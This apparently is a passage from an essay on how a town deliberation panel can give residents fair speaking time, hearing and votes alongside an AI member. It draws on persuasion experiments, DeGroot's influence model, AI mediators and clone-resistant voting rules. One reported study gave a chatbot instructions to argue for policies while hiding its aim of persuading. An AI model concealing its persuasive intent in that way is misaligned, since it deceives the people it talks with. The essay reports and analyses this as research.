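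Finally, speaking order may matter even when everyone gets equal time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that when AI systems debated in sequence, the second debater had a significant advantage. The effect may not be the same for a panel of humans, but drawing lots is an easy way to give everyone the same chance of speaking last.

### Experts against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much these differences affect persuasion in four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data) between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

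In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The partners took turns, and a typical chat had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is how many more points people moved towards the proposal than the comparison group did.

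The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The top four in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which proposals to use, so they were arguing the cases they thought they could argue best. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

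| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over each group is far too large to be due to chance. Among people who had opposed the proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This is perhaps the most useful figure for the budget panel, where changing one resident's mind can decide the vote.

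In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A pound is very little money, but this at least shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said in a survey.

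Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared too. A panel that votes at the end of the hour votes while the AI's influence is still nearly at full strength.

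### Holding the AI to human speed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had gone well, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They learned to write slightly longer messages and make about 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

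Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slower version of the AI, which waited an average of 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 55 words per message, as the debaters did. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The restricted AI did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

Asking the models to be brief didn't work well enough. Some wrote too much and some too little, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target was

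(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the target average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The requested length for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. This controls the average, but individual messages can still be long. A panel that wanted a limit on each message would have to cut off any message that exceeded it.

The comparison between the conditions also shows that writing time means little. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation and took only a few seconds, while the coached debaters wrote about 280 words and spent almost nine minutes replying. The AI had its large lead while using hardly any time, and lost it once the researchers made it take about as long as the humans.

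### Why the limits worked

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI is more persuasive because it gives people more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. These ratings fell almost twice as far as ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

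Liu and colleagues offer another explanation. In their experiment, people took a quiz that paid for correct answers while a partner argued for a particular answer. They chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 59.9% of the time when it was a human paid to persuade them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. If so, a word limit might not help much, because a short message can be just as confident as a long one.

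Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their own conversations. Their AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce the AI's lead. So conviction, at least as measured by word counts, is a poor explanation of these newer results. It could still matter in a quiz, where people often have to judge which partner knows the answer.

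Even so, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only four or five factual claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, while the restricted AI made about 12 and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully or used each one more effectively. The restriction also changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so this experiment can't show which change mattered most. A slower conversation may give people time to think of objections.

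Like any cap on the AI's time, these limits may keep relevant information from the residents. How much this matters depends on whether the missing claims are true, and people in the experiments were bad at judging whether claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

### From a chat to a committee

The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in one-to-one text chats, limits on speed and length removed the tested models' lead over coached experts. It does not show that the same limits would make the AI equal to the residents.

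The residents aren't elite debaters. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as people who had an effect of 9.7 points, while random members of the public had an effect of 4.7 points. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AI at human speed would be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary resident. It isn't realistic to close this gap by giving every resident years of debating practice and two days of coaching.

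A panel also differs from a chat in ways that could help the residents. On a panel, someone else can point out that the AI got the drainage costs wrong, but in the experiments no third person was there to correct it. The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared answers. In a spoken meeting, residents wouldn't lose time to typing.

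But the panel will probably meet more than once. Liu and colleagues found that their model became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. The model argued for wrong answers about half the time, and the researchers think participants complied less once they noticed it was unreliable. An AI that was usually right about the budget might keep its influence, or even gain more.

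### Six-turn debates

Humans seem to have a better chance in a more formal debate. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had a language model face 20 experienced human debaters across 100 Oxford-style debates. Each debate had six turns, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average score.

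The equal turns may not explain this result, because the model and the task also differed from those in the chat experiments. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and the systems in the chat experiments were mostly much newer. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters who had won, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's own opinions moved. A rater can award a debate to one side without changing her opinion about the motion, although in this case the raters' opinions did tend to shift towards the side they thought had won, whether it was the human or the model.

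The model generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. A newer model that also presented better evidence could presumably win far more than half of such debates under the same rules. So the result shows that an older model and skilled humans can be evenly matched when they get equal turns, but not that equal turns were the reason.

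### Minutes, turns, words or claims

A rule of equal speaking time needs a unit, and the choice makes a large difference once an AI is involved.

Allotting equal minutes works reasonably well in a spoken meeting, because everyone speaks at about the same speed and listening takes as long as speaking. It doesn't work in writing, and it wouldn't work in a spoken meeting if the AI could hand out a 40-page report before using its 12 minutes.

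Turns are easy to count in both settings, but equal turns can differ greatly in length. At the message lengths in the chat experiments, an AI with the same number of turns as a debater would write more than five times as many words. In a trial reported in *Diplomat* (Hogan, Baer and Purtilo, 2021), a researcher posing as a chatbot prompted students who had been silent for eight messages, and told students off when they had sent more than half of the messages in a stretch of eight or more. Each of the three quiet students wrote something soon after being prompted. The trial had only one group for each set of rules, so it can't show that the method works. The rule also counted messages, not words, so an AI that sent one 300-word message in every eight would never trigger the warning about speaking too much.

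Word limits are harder to get around. A limit on words per message, combined with a human pace, is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It is the only kind of limit discussed here with experimental evidence that it can remove an AI's lead over strong human opponents. It still leaves room for denser writing. Going by the averages, the restricted AI made more than three factual claims per 100 words, while the coached debaters made fewer than two.

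A limit on distinct claims would therefore be the most direct way to reduce the AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims tracked persuasion more closely than the number of words did. The same limit could apply to everyone and still restrict mainly the AI. With five factual claims each, even the coached debaters would rarely have had to cut anything, while the AI would have had to cut most of what it wrote.

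Factual claims are hard to count. "The wall costs $600,000, and that leaves out the drainage" could be one claim or two, and a chair who preferred the road repairs might count it as two. Software can do the counting, as it did in the experiments, but then the panel has an AI referee as well as an AI member. Some of what matters in a budget debate also isn't a factual claim. The river resident may want to describe what it is like to carry her children upstairs at night as the water rises, and an AI that had reached its limit on factual claims could tell moving stories too.

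Current evidence suggests that a word limit combined with a human pace of posting protects the residents most in a written discussion. In a spoken discussion, equal speaking time protects them about as well, provided the AI can't add written material. A limit on the number of claims might protect them better, but nobody seems to have tested one.

A stronger system could still gain under all of these rules, because it is better at choosing what to say. In an invented example, a resident knows five arguments about the budget and the AI knows 200. Each argument's persuasive value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the values add up. Without a limit, the resident's arguments are worth 2.5 on average and the AI's are worth 100. If each may make only their three best arguments, the resident's total is 2.0 on average and the AI's is 2.97. The limit reduces the AI's total from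 40 times the resident's to about 1.5 times.

A tighter limit reduces the AI's advantage further. With one argument each, the AI's best argument is worth only about a fifth more than the resident's best. But the panel would then divide $1 million after hearing only five arguments.

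## Equal hearing

Equal hearing is the norm that every participant's contribution receives the same attention and consideration from the others. If the other members of the budget panel look at their phones while the river resident uses all 12 of her minutes, she has equal speaking time but not equal hearing.

People who ask for equal hearing may want different things. Equal exposure means every contribution reaches the same listeners. The panel fails at this if everyone gets the AI's report in advance but the river resident's letter stays in a drawer at the town hall. Equal effort means listeners try as hard to understand one speaker as another, for instance by asking a question when a point is unclear. Equal weight means every speaker's view counts equally when a listener makes up her mind.

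A resident can read every page of the AI's report, work hard to follow it and still conclude that it is wrong. She has then given the AI equal exposure and effort, but given its view no weight in her conclusion. The chair can enforce equal exposure by deciding what goes into everyone's folder. He can check effort only roughly, perhaps by asking members to restate each other's arguments, and he can't observe how much weight they give those arguments.

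Listeners who put equal effort into understanding an AI and a nervous resident will understand the AI better. The AI's sentences are usually clear, while the resident may need three attempts to explain why the wall matters to her. To understand both equally well, listeners would have to put more effort into understanding her.

### The Athenian jurors' oath

Every year 6,000 Athenian men swore an oath before serving as judges in the city's courts. *The Rule of Law in Athenian Democracy* (Harris, 2006) lists four promises that scholars generally agree it contained: to vote according to the laws and decrees, to keep to the charge, to listen to accuser and defendant equally, and to use their fairest judgement. The text of the oath in Demosthenes' *Against Timocrates* (translated 1935) includes the words "I will give impartial hearing to prosecutor and defendant alike". Harris argues that a later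 writer composed this text and added it to the speech, but other speeches from the period confirm that the promise was genuine.

In *On the Crown* (translated 1926), Demosthenes argues that the promise required jurors to drop their prejudices, show both sides equal favour, and let each litigant arrange his case as he saw fit. The last requirement is easy to overlook on a budget panel. If the AI speaks first and presents the whole choice as a comparison of costs per household, the others may listen to the river resident but ask her only about costs, leaving her less free to present her case in her own way.

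Demosthenes had practical reasons to insist on the oath. He was replying to an accuser, and he thought people enjoy hearing abuse more than hearing a man defend his own record. He also argued in *On the Crown* that the accuser gains from speaking first, and that a defendant can overcome this only if every juror hears both sides before reaching a final conclusion. Jurors apparently didn't always wait. One complaint from the period was that they listened to whatever the accuser said and sometimes wouldn't listen to the accused at all.

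The oath therefore required jurors to hear both the accuser and the defendant, make an effort to understand them, and keep an open mind. It can't have required jurors to give both sides equal weight, because they could then never reach a verdict.

### Lazar on sharing out attention

Athenian jurors had to hear only two sides in a day, but a town with an AI member may have more to read than anyone has time for, so somebody has to decide what gets attention. Seth Lazar discusses the same problem for social media in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*. He argues that when publishing costs almost nothing, attention becomes the scarce resource, and the platforms that distribute it can do so justly or unjustly.

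The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung defend a right to a fair opportunity for expression but deny that it includes a right to have others listen. Lazar thinks moral equals owe each other slightly more. On his view, a speaker has a right to a first hearing from some suitable audience, although she can lose it through what she then says. For attention beyond that, he borrows a principle the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs. It allows audiences to go to speakers who have more talent or try harder, but nobody should lose the chance to reach an audience for a morally irrelevant reason.

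Lazar considers a simple form of equal exposure, a feed that shows the newest posts first. He grants that it treats speakers as equals in one respect, because nobody judges whose post is better. But it leaves readers to do all the sorting and misses the chance to direct their attention to what would serve them. With an AI member, the feed would also stop being equal in any useful sense, because the AI could post every minute and push the river resident's message off the screen.

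A right that rests on moral equality doesn't extend to an AI that cannot be wronged. Lazar also allows trade-offs between speakers' interests and those of their audience, so the residents could give such an AI only as much attention as its advice deserves.

People who take a seat on a public panel can't refuse to listen to one another, because they have agreed to hear the other members, much as Athenian jurors agreed to listen when they swore their oath. Without such an agreement, a speaker generally can't force people to listen. Chan (2024), in *Understanding Free Speech as a Two-Way Right*, compares communication with marriage, which someone may enter with a willing partner but can't demand from an unwilling one.

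### DeGroot's model

On the panel, unlike in a court, the listeners also speak. This makes it harder to say what equal hearing would achieve, because each member's opinion influences the others' opinions, which in turn influence hers. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this process in 1974.

In the model, everyone starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as how much to spend on the flood wall. In each round, every member replaces her opinion with an average of everyone's current opinions, including her own. The weights in her average stay the same from round to round and add up to 1. If x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds and W is the table of weights, with one row per listener, then

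x(t+1) = W x(t).

As long as everyone gives some weight to everyone, the opinions converge on a single number. That number is a weighted average of the opinions the members started with, and each member's weight in it is her long-run influence. The list of influences, s, is the one that satisfies

s = sW, with the entries of s adding up to 1.

Mathematicians call s the stationary vector of W. A member is influential if influential members give her a lot of weight, and she keeps influence by giving a lot of weight to herself.

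Suppose each of the four residents puts a weight of 0.5 on her own opinion and 0.125 on that of each other member, including the AI. If the AI does the same, everyone's influence is 1/5. Now suppose the AI puts 0.9 on its own opinion and only 0.025 on each resident's. Write a for the AI's influence and h for each resident's. The equation for the AI is

a = 0.9a + 4 × 0.125h,

so a = 5h. Since a + 4h = 1, the AI's influence is 5/9 and each resident's is 1/9.

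The table shows what this would do to the budget if each resident initially wanted to spend $200,000 on the wall and the AI wanted to spend $650,000. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Residents, if the AI puts 0.5 on itself | AI | Residents, if the AI puts 0.9 on itself | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 650 | 200 | 650 |
| After 1 round | 256 | 425 | 256 | 605 |
| After 2 rounds | 277 | 341 | 300 | 570 |
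| After 3 rounds | 285 | 309 | 334 | 543 |
| Long run | 290 | 290 | 450 | 450 |

In both cases, the residents give the AI the same weight as they give each other, and after one round their positions have moved by the same amount. The panel still spends $160,000 more on the wall when the AI hardly listens to them. Equal hearing by the residents is therefore not enough to protect their influence, because the AI has to listen to them too.

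In this example, the AI has five times a resident's influence. That ratio equals the weight each resident gives the AI divided by the weight it gives her, or 0.125/0.025. The residents could make everyone's influence equal by cutting the AI's weight to 0.025 and dividing the rest evenly among themselves, but they would then be hearing the AI less than they hear each other. The problem isn't unique to AI, since a stubborn resident who put 0.9 on her own opinion would also get an influence of 5/9. Unlike the AI, though, she gets tired, and the others can appeal to her as a neighbour.

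DeGroot's model keeps the weights fixed, whereas real people change how much they trust a speaker, especially after catching her in a mistake. Nobody in the model gives a reason or learns a new fact. A resident may also hear the AI's estimate once from the AI and again from a neighbour who has adopted it, and the model treats the repetition as new evidence. Real groups often don't reach agreement, and the budget panel votes after an hour, when opinions might still be closer to where they were in the third round than to where they would settle in the long run. Finally, the model represents only equal weight, not exposure or effort.

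The model also doesn't measure whether anyone deserves their influence. It gives the same result whether an AI puts a weight of 0.9 on its own opinion because it has read the accounts and the residents are guessing, or because its developer trained it to defend whatever it said first.

### Ten pairs of teachers and an AI

An experiment run before most people had used a capable chatbot gives some idea of how a group listens to an AI member. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) put 20 English teachers in China into ten pairs and added an AI system called AESER to each pair. Each group had to rank three essays about patience by American seventh-graders. AESER had the same rights as the teachers. It read the essays, presented its ranking, asked and answered questions, and had one vote.

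AESER was partly a simulation. A machine-learning model scored the essays and picked out the sentences that had most affected its scores. A hidden human operator decided when the system spoke and which prepared answer it gave to a question. The system asked its own questions only after about five seconds of silence. It could change its ranking only if it had been uncertain about two essays and both teachers agreed.

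The two teachers in each group talked mostly to each other. They felt less heard by AESER than by each other, and said that it repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. One teacher thought its opinion depended on its initial inputs and not on anything the group said. Eleven of the 20 teachers preferred to think of it as an assistant.

Yet nine of the ten groups finished with the ranking that AESER had proposed at the start. The initial rankings suggest that this was mostly because teachers already agreed with AESER, rather than because it controlled the outcome. Before the discussion, one teacher agreed with it in seven groups and both did in an eighth, so its ranking already had a majority in eight groups. In one of the other two groups, both teachers switched to AESER's ranking, and in the other they persuaded AESER to change its own.

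AESER's vote still broke a tie between two teachers who disagreed in seven groups, and it seems to have put pressure on the teacher left in the minority. Five of these seven teachers adopted the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. Many said their human colleague had persuaded them. But one teacher said she had still disagreed after hearing her colleague, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI had given the same ranking. Half the teachers found AESER more credible because it had learned from about a thousand essays.

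The study had no all-human groups of three for comparison, so a third teacher might have had the same effect. The study also shows that hearing among humans can be very unequal even without an AI. One teacher estimated that senior colleagues' opinions carried more than 90% of the weight in such decisions. Another said the group focused more on the essay itself with AESER there, whereas she might not argue with a senior or loud colleague.

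Eight teachers supported an equal vote for AESER, and five strongly opposed it. Some of the others would have accepted a smaller vote, or an equal one after getting to know the system better. Their doubts were partly about how limited its answers were, a problem that current language models have largely overcome. A language model can follow a discussion and respond to the point someone has just made, so it would probably take a fuller part in the conversation. It's less clear whether it would revise its opinion more readily, which is what matters in DeGroot's model.

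### What a label changes

Knowing that a speaker is an AI might lead people to discount what it says, or to trust it too much because it sounds like an expert. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that people tend to rate news and other content as less trustworthy when it carries an AI label.

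Gallegos and colleagues tested whether such labels also make a message less persuasive. In July 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read a message, written by a language model, in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The rise was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. Older readers, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

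This suggests that people's stated distrust of AI is a poor guide to how much weight they give its views. A resident who says she doesn't trust the AI may still move towards its view.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test with live conversations and a much newer model. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the notice together with the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy, rely on facts and evidence, and hide its aim of persuading.

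| What people saw | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably had no effect because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This experiment suggests that telling people this won't do much on its own to protect chatbot users.

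Seeing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect. But people who saw them wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, and reported arguing back more in their own minds than the group with only the label. They seem to have put more effort into the conversation while giving the AI's views less weight, so a drop in an AI's influence doesn't prove that people have refused to hear it.

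The lower figure doesn't show that they judged better. They may have rejected the chatbot's weakest claims or discounted everything it said, including what was true. The notice also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. An AI member with nothing embarrassing in its instructions might lose much less influence when the town publishes them.

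Both experiments tested people individually, with no chance to discuss the message with neighbours. On a panel, one sceptical resident could make the others more careful. But the teachers' experience suggests that an AI's agreement with one member can make another give up her view.

### An AI that hears everyone

An AI mediator can also read 500 letters about the budget, which four residents can't easily do, and in that sense it could give everyone equal exposure. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues discuss. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the importance of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

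The system works by holding a simulated election:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, given the opinion she wrote, and turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
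4. The Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system can also return several of the top drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms added.
6. The members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election mattered most.

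In the first round, the statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, they gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. This seems to conflict with Jarrett and colleagues' finding that their similar mediator tended to disregard criticisms that were very different from the rest. The two results may be compatible, since a minority of several people who share a view is different from one person with an unusual objection, and the river resident could be in either position.

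As described, the procedure never requires the members to read each other's opinions. The system takes in everything, while each member sees a statement that the system has written, so whoever controls the system has considerable power. If none of the 32 drafts mentions flooding, no method of counting can select one that does. The second model can also predict some people's rankings less accurately than others'. Tessler and colleagues mention people who don't write in standard English as a group at risk. They also point out that a designer could change the counting rule to give minorities more say. That might be a good idea, but it is a political choice that few participants would notice.

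DeGroot's model shows how large this power could be. Suppose the panel uses an AI mediator and the four residents read only its summary, not each other's letters. In each round, each resident's new opinion is halfway between her current opinion and the summary, which is a weighted average of all four current opinions. If the summary gives the river resident a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, her long-run influence is 0.1 and theirs is 0.3 each, even if everyone reads the summary carefully. The result is the same however much the residents trust the summary, as long as they all trust it equally and give it some weight.

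The Habermas Machine partly protects against this, because members can reject a statement that leaves them out. But members are more likely to notice when their own view is missing than when somebody else's is. The river resident will notice if the flood is left out, but the road enthusiast can't notice that a letter is missing if he never saw it. The town could reduce the problem by sending out the original letters with the summary and letting each writer correct the sentence meant to represent her.

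### Should good reasons get equal weight?

Equal exposure and equal effort are easy to defend, but it's not obvious why anyone should want equal weight. People discuss a decision partly to find out who is right. If the AI checked the contractor's price and a resident guessed it, someone who gives both figures the same weight learns less from the discussion than she could have.

Giving every member's estimate equal weight can make the panel less accurate. Suppose the four residents and the AI each estimate the price of the wall. Each resident's typical error (the standard deviation) is $200,000 and the AI's is $50,000, and the errors are independent and unbiased. Equal weight would be a bad rule here, because the plain average has a typical error of about $81,000, which is worse than the AI's estimate alone. The best average weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. This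 gives the AI 80% of the weight and each resident 5%, and the typical error falls to about $45,000, so the residents' estimates still help a little.

This objection seems right about matters of fact. But, as with Mill's extra votes, knowing more about prices doesn't settle what residents should care about, so the calculation doesn't justify giving the AI 80% of the influence on the whole budget. The weight each participant gets should depend on the claim being made. The river resident is a better source than the AI on how much a flood would disrupt her life.

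There is also the practical difficulty that listeners respond to reasons that seem good to them, and an AI can supply such reasons for almost anything. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested argued for whichever of 60 policy positions the experiment assigned to it, and people who hadn't seen its instructions moved towards those positions by about 13 points on average. Because the positions were assigned, the chatbot's support for one didn't show that it had examined the issue and found that side right. Lazar has a related doubt about asking citizens to justify their views by appeal to the common good. He thinks that doing this well may reflect cleverness more than reasonableness, and that people who are already privileged will find it easier. An AI that can produce a polished argument on request is an extreme case of this problem.

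It is better to equalise scrutiny and opportunity for influence than to aim for equal weight. The dominant view of political equality already requires equal opportunity for influence. To have that opportunity, the river resident should get the first hearing that Lazar describes, before the others settle on a view, and enough questions to make her point clear. If the others then understand her argument and reject it, they haven't wronged her. The Athenian jurors promised most of this.

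Equal scrutiny means listeners apply the same standard to a claim whoever makes it. If the panel asks the river resident for evidence that the wall would work, it should ask the AI for evidence that the roads need repair. This is hard when the AI has no limits on speed and length, because it can make far more claims than anyone has time to check. If the panel can check ten claims and the AI has made 37, it has to treat the other 27 as unproven, however convincing they sound. Otherwise the AI would get less scrutiny per claim than anyone else.

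Holding everyone to the same standard needn't mean requiring the same kind of evidence. The AI can cite a document for nearly every sentence, while the river resident may have only her memory of water coming under the door. Her account is good evidence about what happened in her house, and a panel that accepted only documents would exclude most of what she knows. Equal scrutiny should also apply to motives, so if the town publishes the AI's instructions, the road enthusiast should have to disclose that his brother owns a paving company.

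The AI might still dominate after all this, because its claims hold up more often when checked. On factual questions, that seems acceptable. It is roughly the kind of influence that Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow experts. If the residents have had a real chance to test the AI's figures and still follow them, they have little to complain about.

The residents would have reason to complain if the AI couldn't learn anything from them. But an AI that moved halfway towards every mistaken guess would be a poor adviser, so it shouldn't simply put more weight on their opinions, as DeGroot's example might suggest. It should change its recommendation when a resident shows that the drainage costs are wrong, and keep it when someone merely repeats an objection more loudly. The town could test this before the meeting by giving the AI one real correction and one baseless objection. If it ignores both, the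 residents have good reason to give its opinions less weight than they give each other's.

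## Counting AI participants: copies, shared models and votes

Rules such as "12 minutes each" or "one vote each" work only if everyone agrees how many participants there are. Four residents are easy to count, but somebody has to decide how many participants an AI system counts as, because the town could run the same system as one member or as fifty.

If the panel has four human residents and k running copies of an AI, and each participant gets equal speaking time, the copies get k/(4+k) of the meeting. One copy gets 20% and four copies get half. Fifty copies get 93%, which leaves each resident 67 seconds of an hour-long meeting.

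### What counts as one participant

The panel could count running copies, models (the trained systems that copies share), developers, or the people the AI systems represent. Suppose company A supplies three copies of one model and one copy of another, and company B supplies two copies of its only model. One of these six AI participants is a delegate for a fifth resident who couldn't come, and the other five represent nobody.

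| Unit of counting | AI side's shares | AI side's part of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 6 of 10 | 36 minutes |
| Model | 3 of 7 | 26 minutes |
| Developer | 2 of 6 | 20 minutes |
| Person represented | 1 of 5 | 12 minutes |

Counting copies is the easiest rule to abuse, since anyone who wants a larger share can start more copies. The count is also a poor measure of how many distinct participants or views there are, because one running system can write statements for five characters with different names, and five running systems can all write the same statement.

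Counting models stops this, but it can be unfair to users. If two neighbours who disagree about the flood wall send delegates that happen to use the same model, the neighbours would have to share one vote. A developer could also adjust a model slightly and present the result as a new one.

Counting developers would prevent that trick, though a developer could still be counted more than once by using subsidiaries. It also assumes that systems from different companies produce their answers independently, which is doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

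The best rule for votes is to count the people represented. A resident has one vote whether she sends one AI delegate or a hundred, and an AI that represents nobody has none. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar distinction between companies, which speak for people, and swarms of autonomous agents. A town would have to check that each person exists and has only one vote, but towns already do this at elections.

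The panel doesn't have to use the same unit for everything. Speaking time could go by model when the AI systems represent nobody, because a second copy rarely has anything to add. For evidence, what matters is how independent the copies' errors are. If k estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

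independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.9, fifty copies that estimate the price of the wall are worth about 1.1 independent estimates, so the residents learn almost nothing from the other 49.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Discounting copies is easy to defend if none of them has standing, but harder for Emma, the brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, who plausibly has a claim to a vote. If her makers create a thousand Emmas, each has her own experiences from then on, and hurting one doesn't hurt the others, so they can't reasonably count as one person just because they started out the same.

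In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply far faster than humans. They think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity. Giving every mind one vote seems naive in this sense, because whoever could pay for the most computers could win an election by creating enough voters just before it. Human parents also create new voters, but their children take about 18 years to reach voting age and often vote differently from them.

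One solution is to split the vote. If Emma has one vote and makes 99 copies of herself, each of the hundred gets a hundredth of a vote, so nobody gains power by copying themselves. But each copy has the same interests as any other adult, and she would have almost no say because of how she came to exist.

The alternative to splitting votes is to limit how fast anyone may create minds that will have a vote. This restricts reproduction, and most people would be outraged if a government did that to humans. It still seems better, because everyone who exists keeps a full vote. A waiting period before new minds could vote would also help, especially if it gave them time to develop different opinions.

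### Voting rules that resist duplicates

Some voting rules work well despite duplicates, as long as the duplicates are options on the ballot. The economist Nicolaus Tideman calls options *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. In a 1987 paper, he proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, meaning nobody can help or harm an option by adding near-copies of it.

The Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks another option below it, fails this test. Suppose three voters prefer the wall to road repairs and two prefer the repairs, so the wall wins 3–2. An AI then proposes the same repairs with a different contractor, and everyone ranks this version just below the original. The original repairs now win with seven points, against six for the wall and two for the new version, although no voter has changed her mind about the wall or the original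 repairs.

The Schulze method, which Habermolt and the Habermas Machine both use, is independent of clones. In its pairwise comparisons, the wall still beats each version of the repairs 3–2. This protection is useful when an AI can draft a hundred proposals in a minute.

The Schulze method does not protect against duplicate voters. If two copies of the AI join and vote for the roads, the roads win 4–3 under this method too. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can ever gain by casting extra votes under other names. Vincent Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) describes the false-name-proof rules that also treat all options alike and never make anyone regret voting. With two options, the best such rule chooses the option that everybody votes for and picks one at random if voters disagree.

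That rule would work very badly for a budget panel, since a single dissenting copy could force a coin toss against four residents. In a later paper, Liad Wagman and Conitzer showed that much better rules exist if each extra vote costs something, but a copy of an AI costs very little. So the town can't rely on a voting rule alone and has to check who is behind each ballot.

### The voting power of a bloc

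Several members who always vote alike form a bloc, and a bloc can have much more power than its share of the votes suggests. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). A well-known example is the county board of Nassau, New York, where six representatives had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and 58 votes were enough to win. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could win together, so the one with 21 votes could never change a result.

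The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the groups of supporters in which she is decisive, meaning that the group wins with her and loses without her. Her index is that count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

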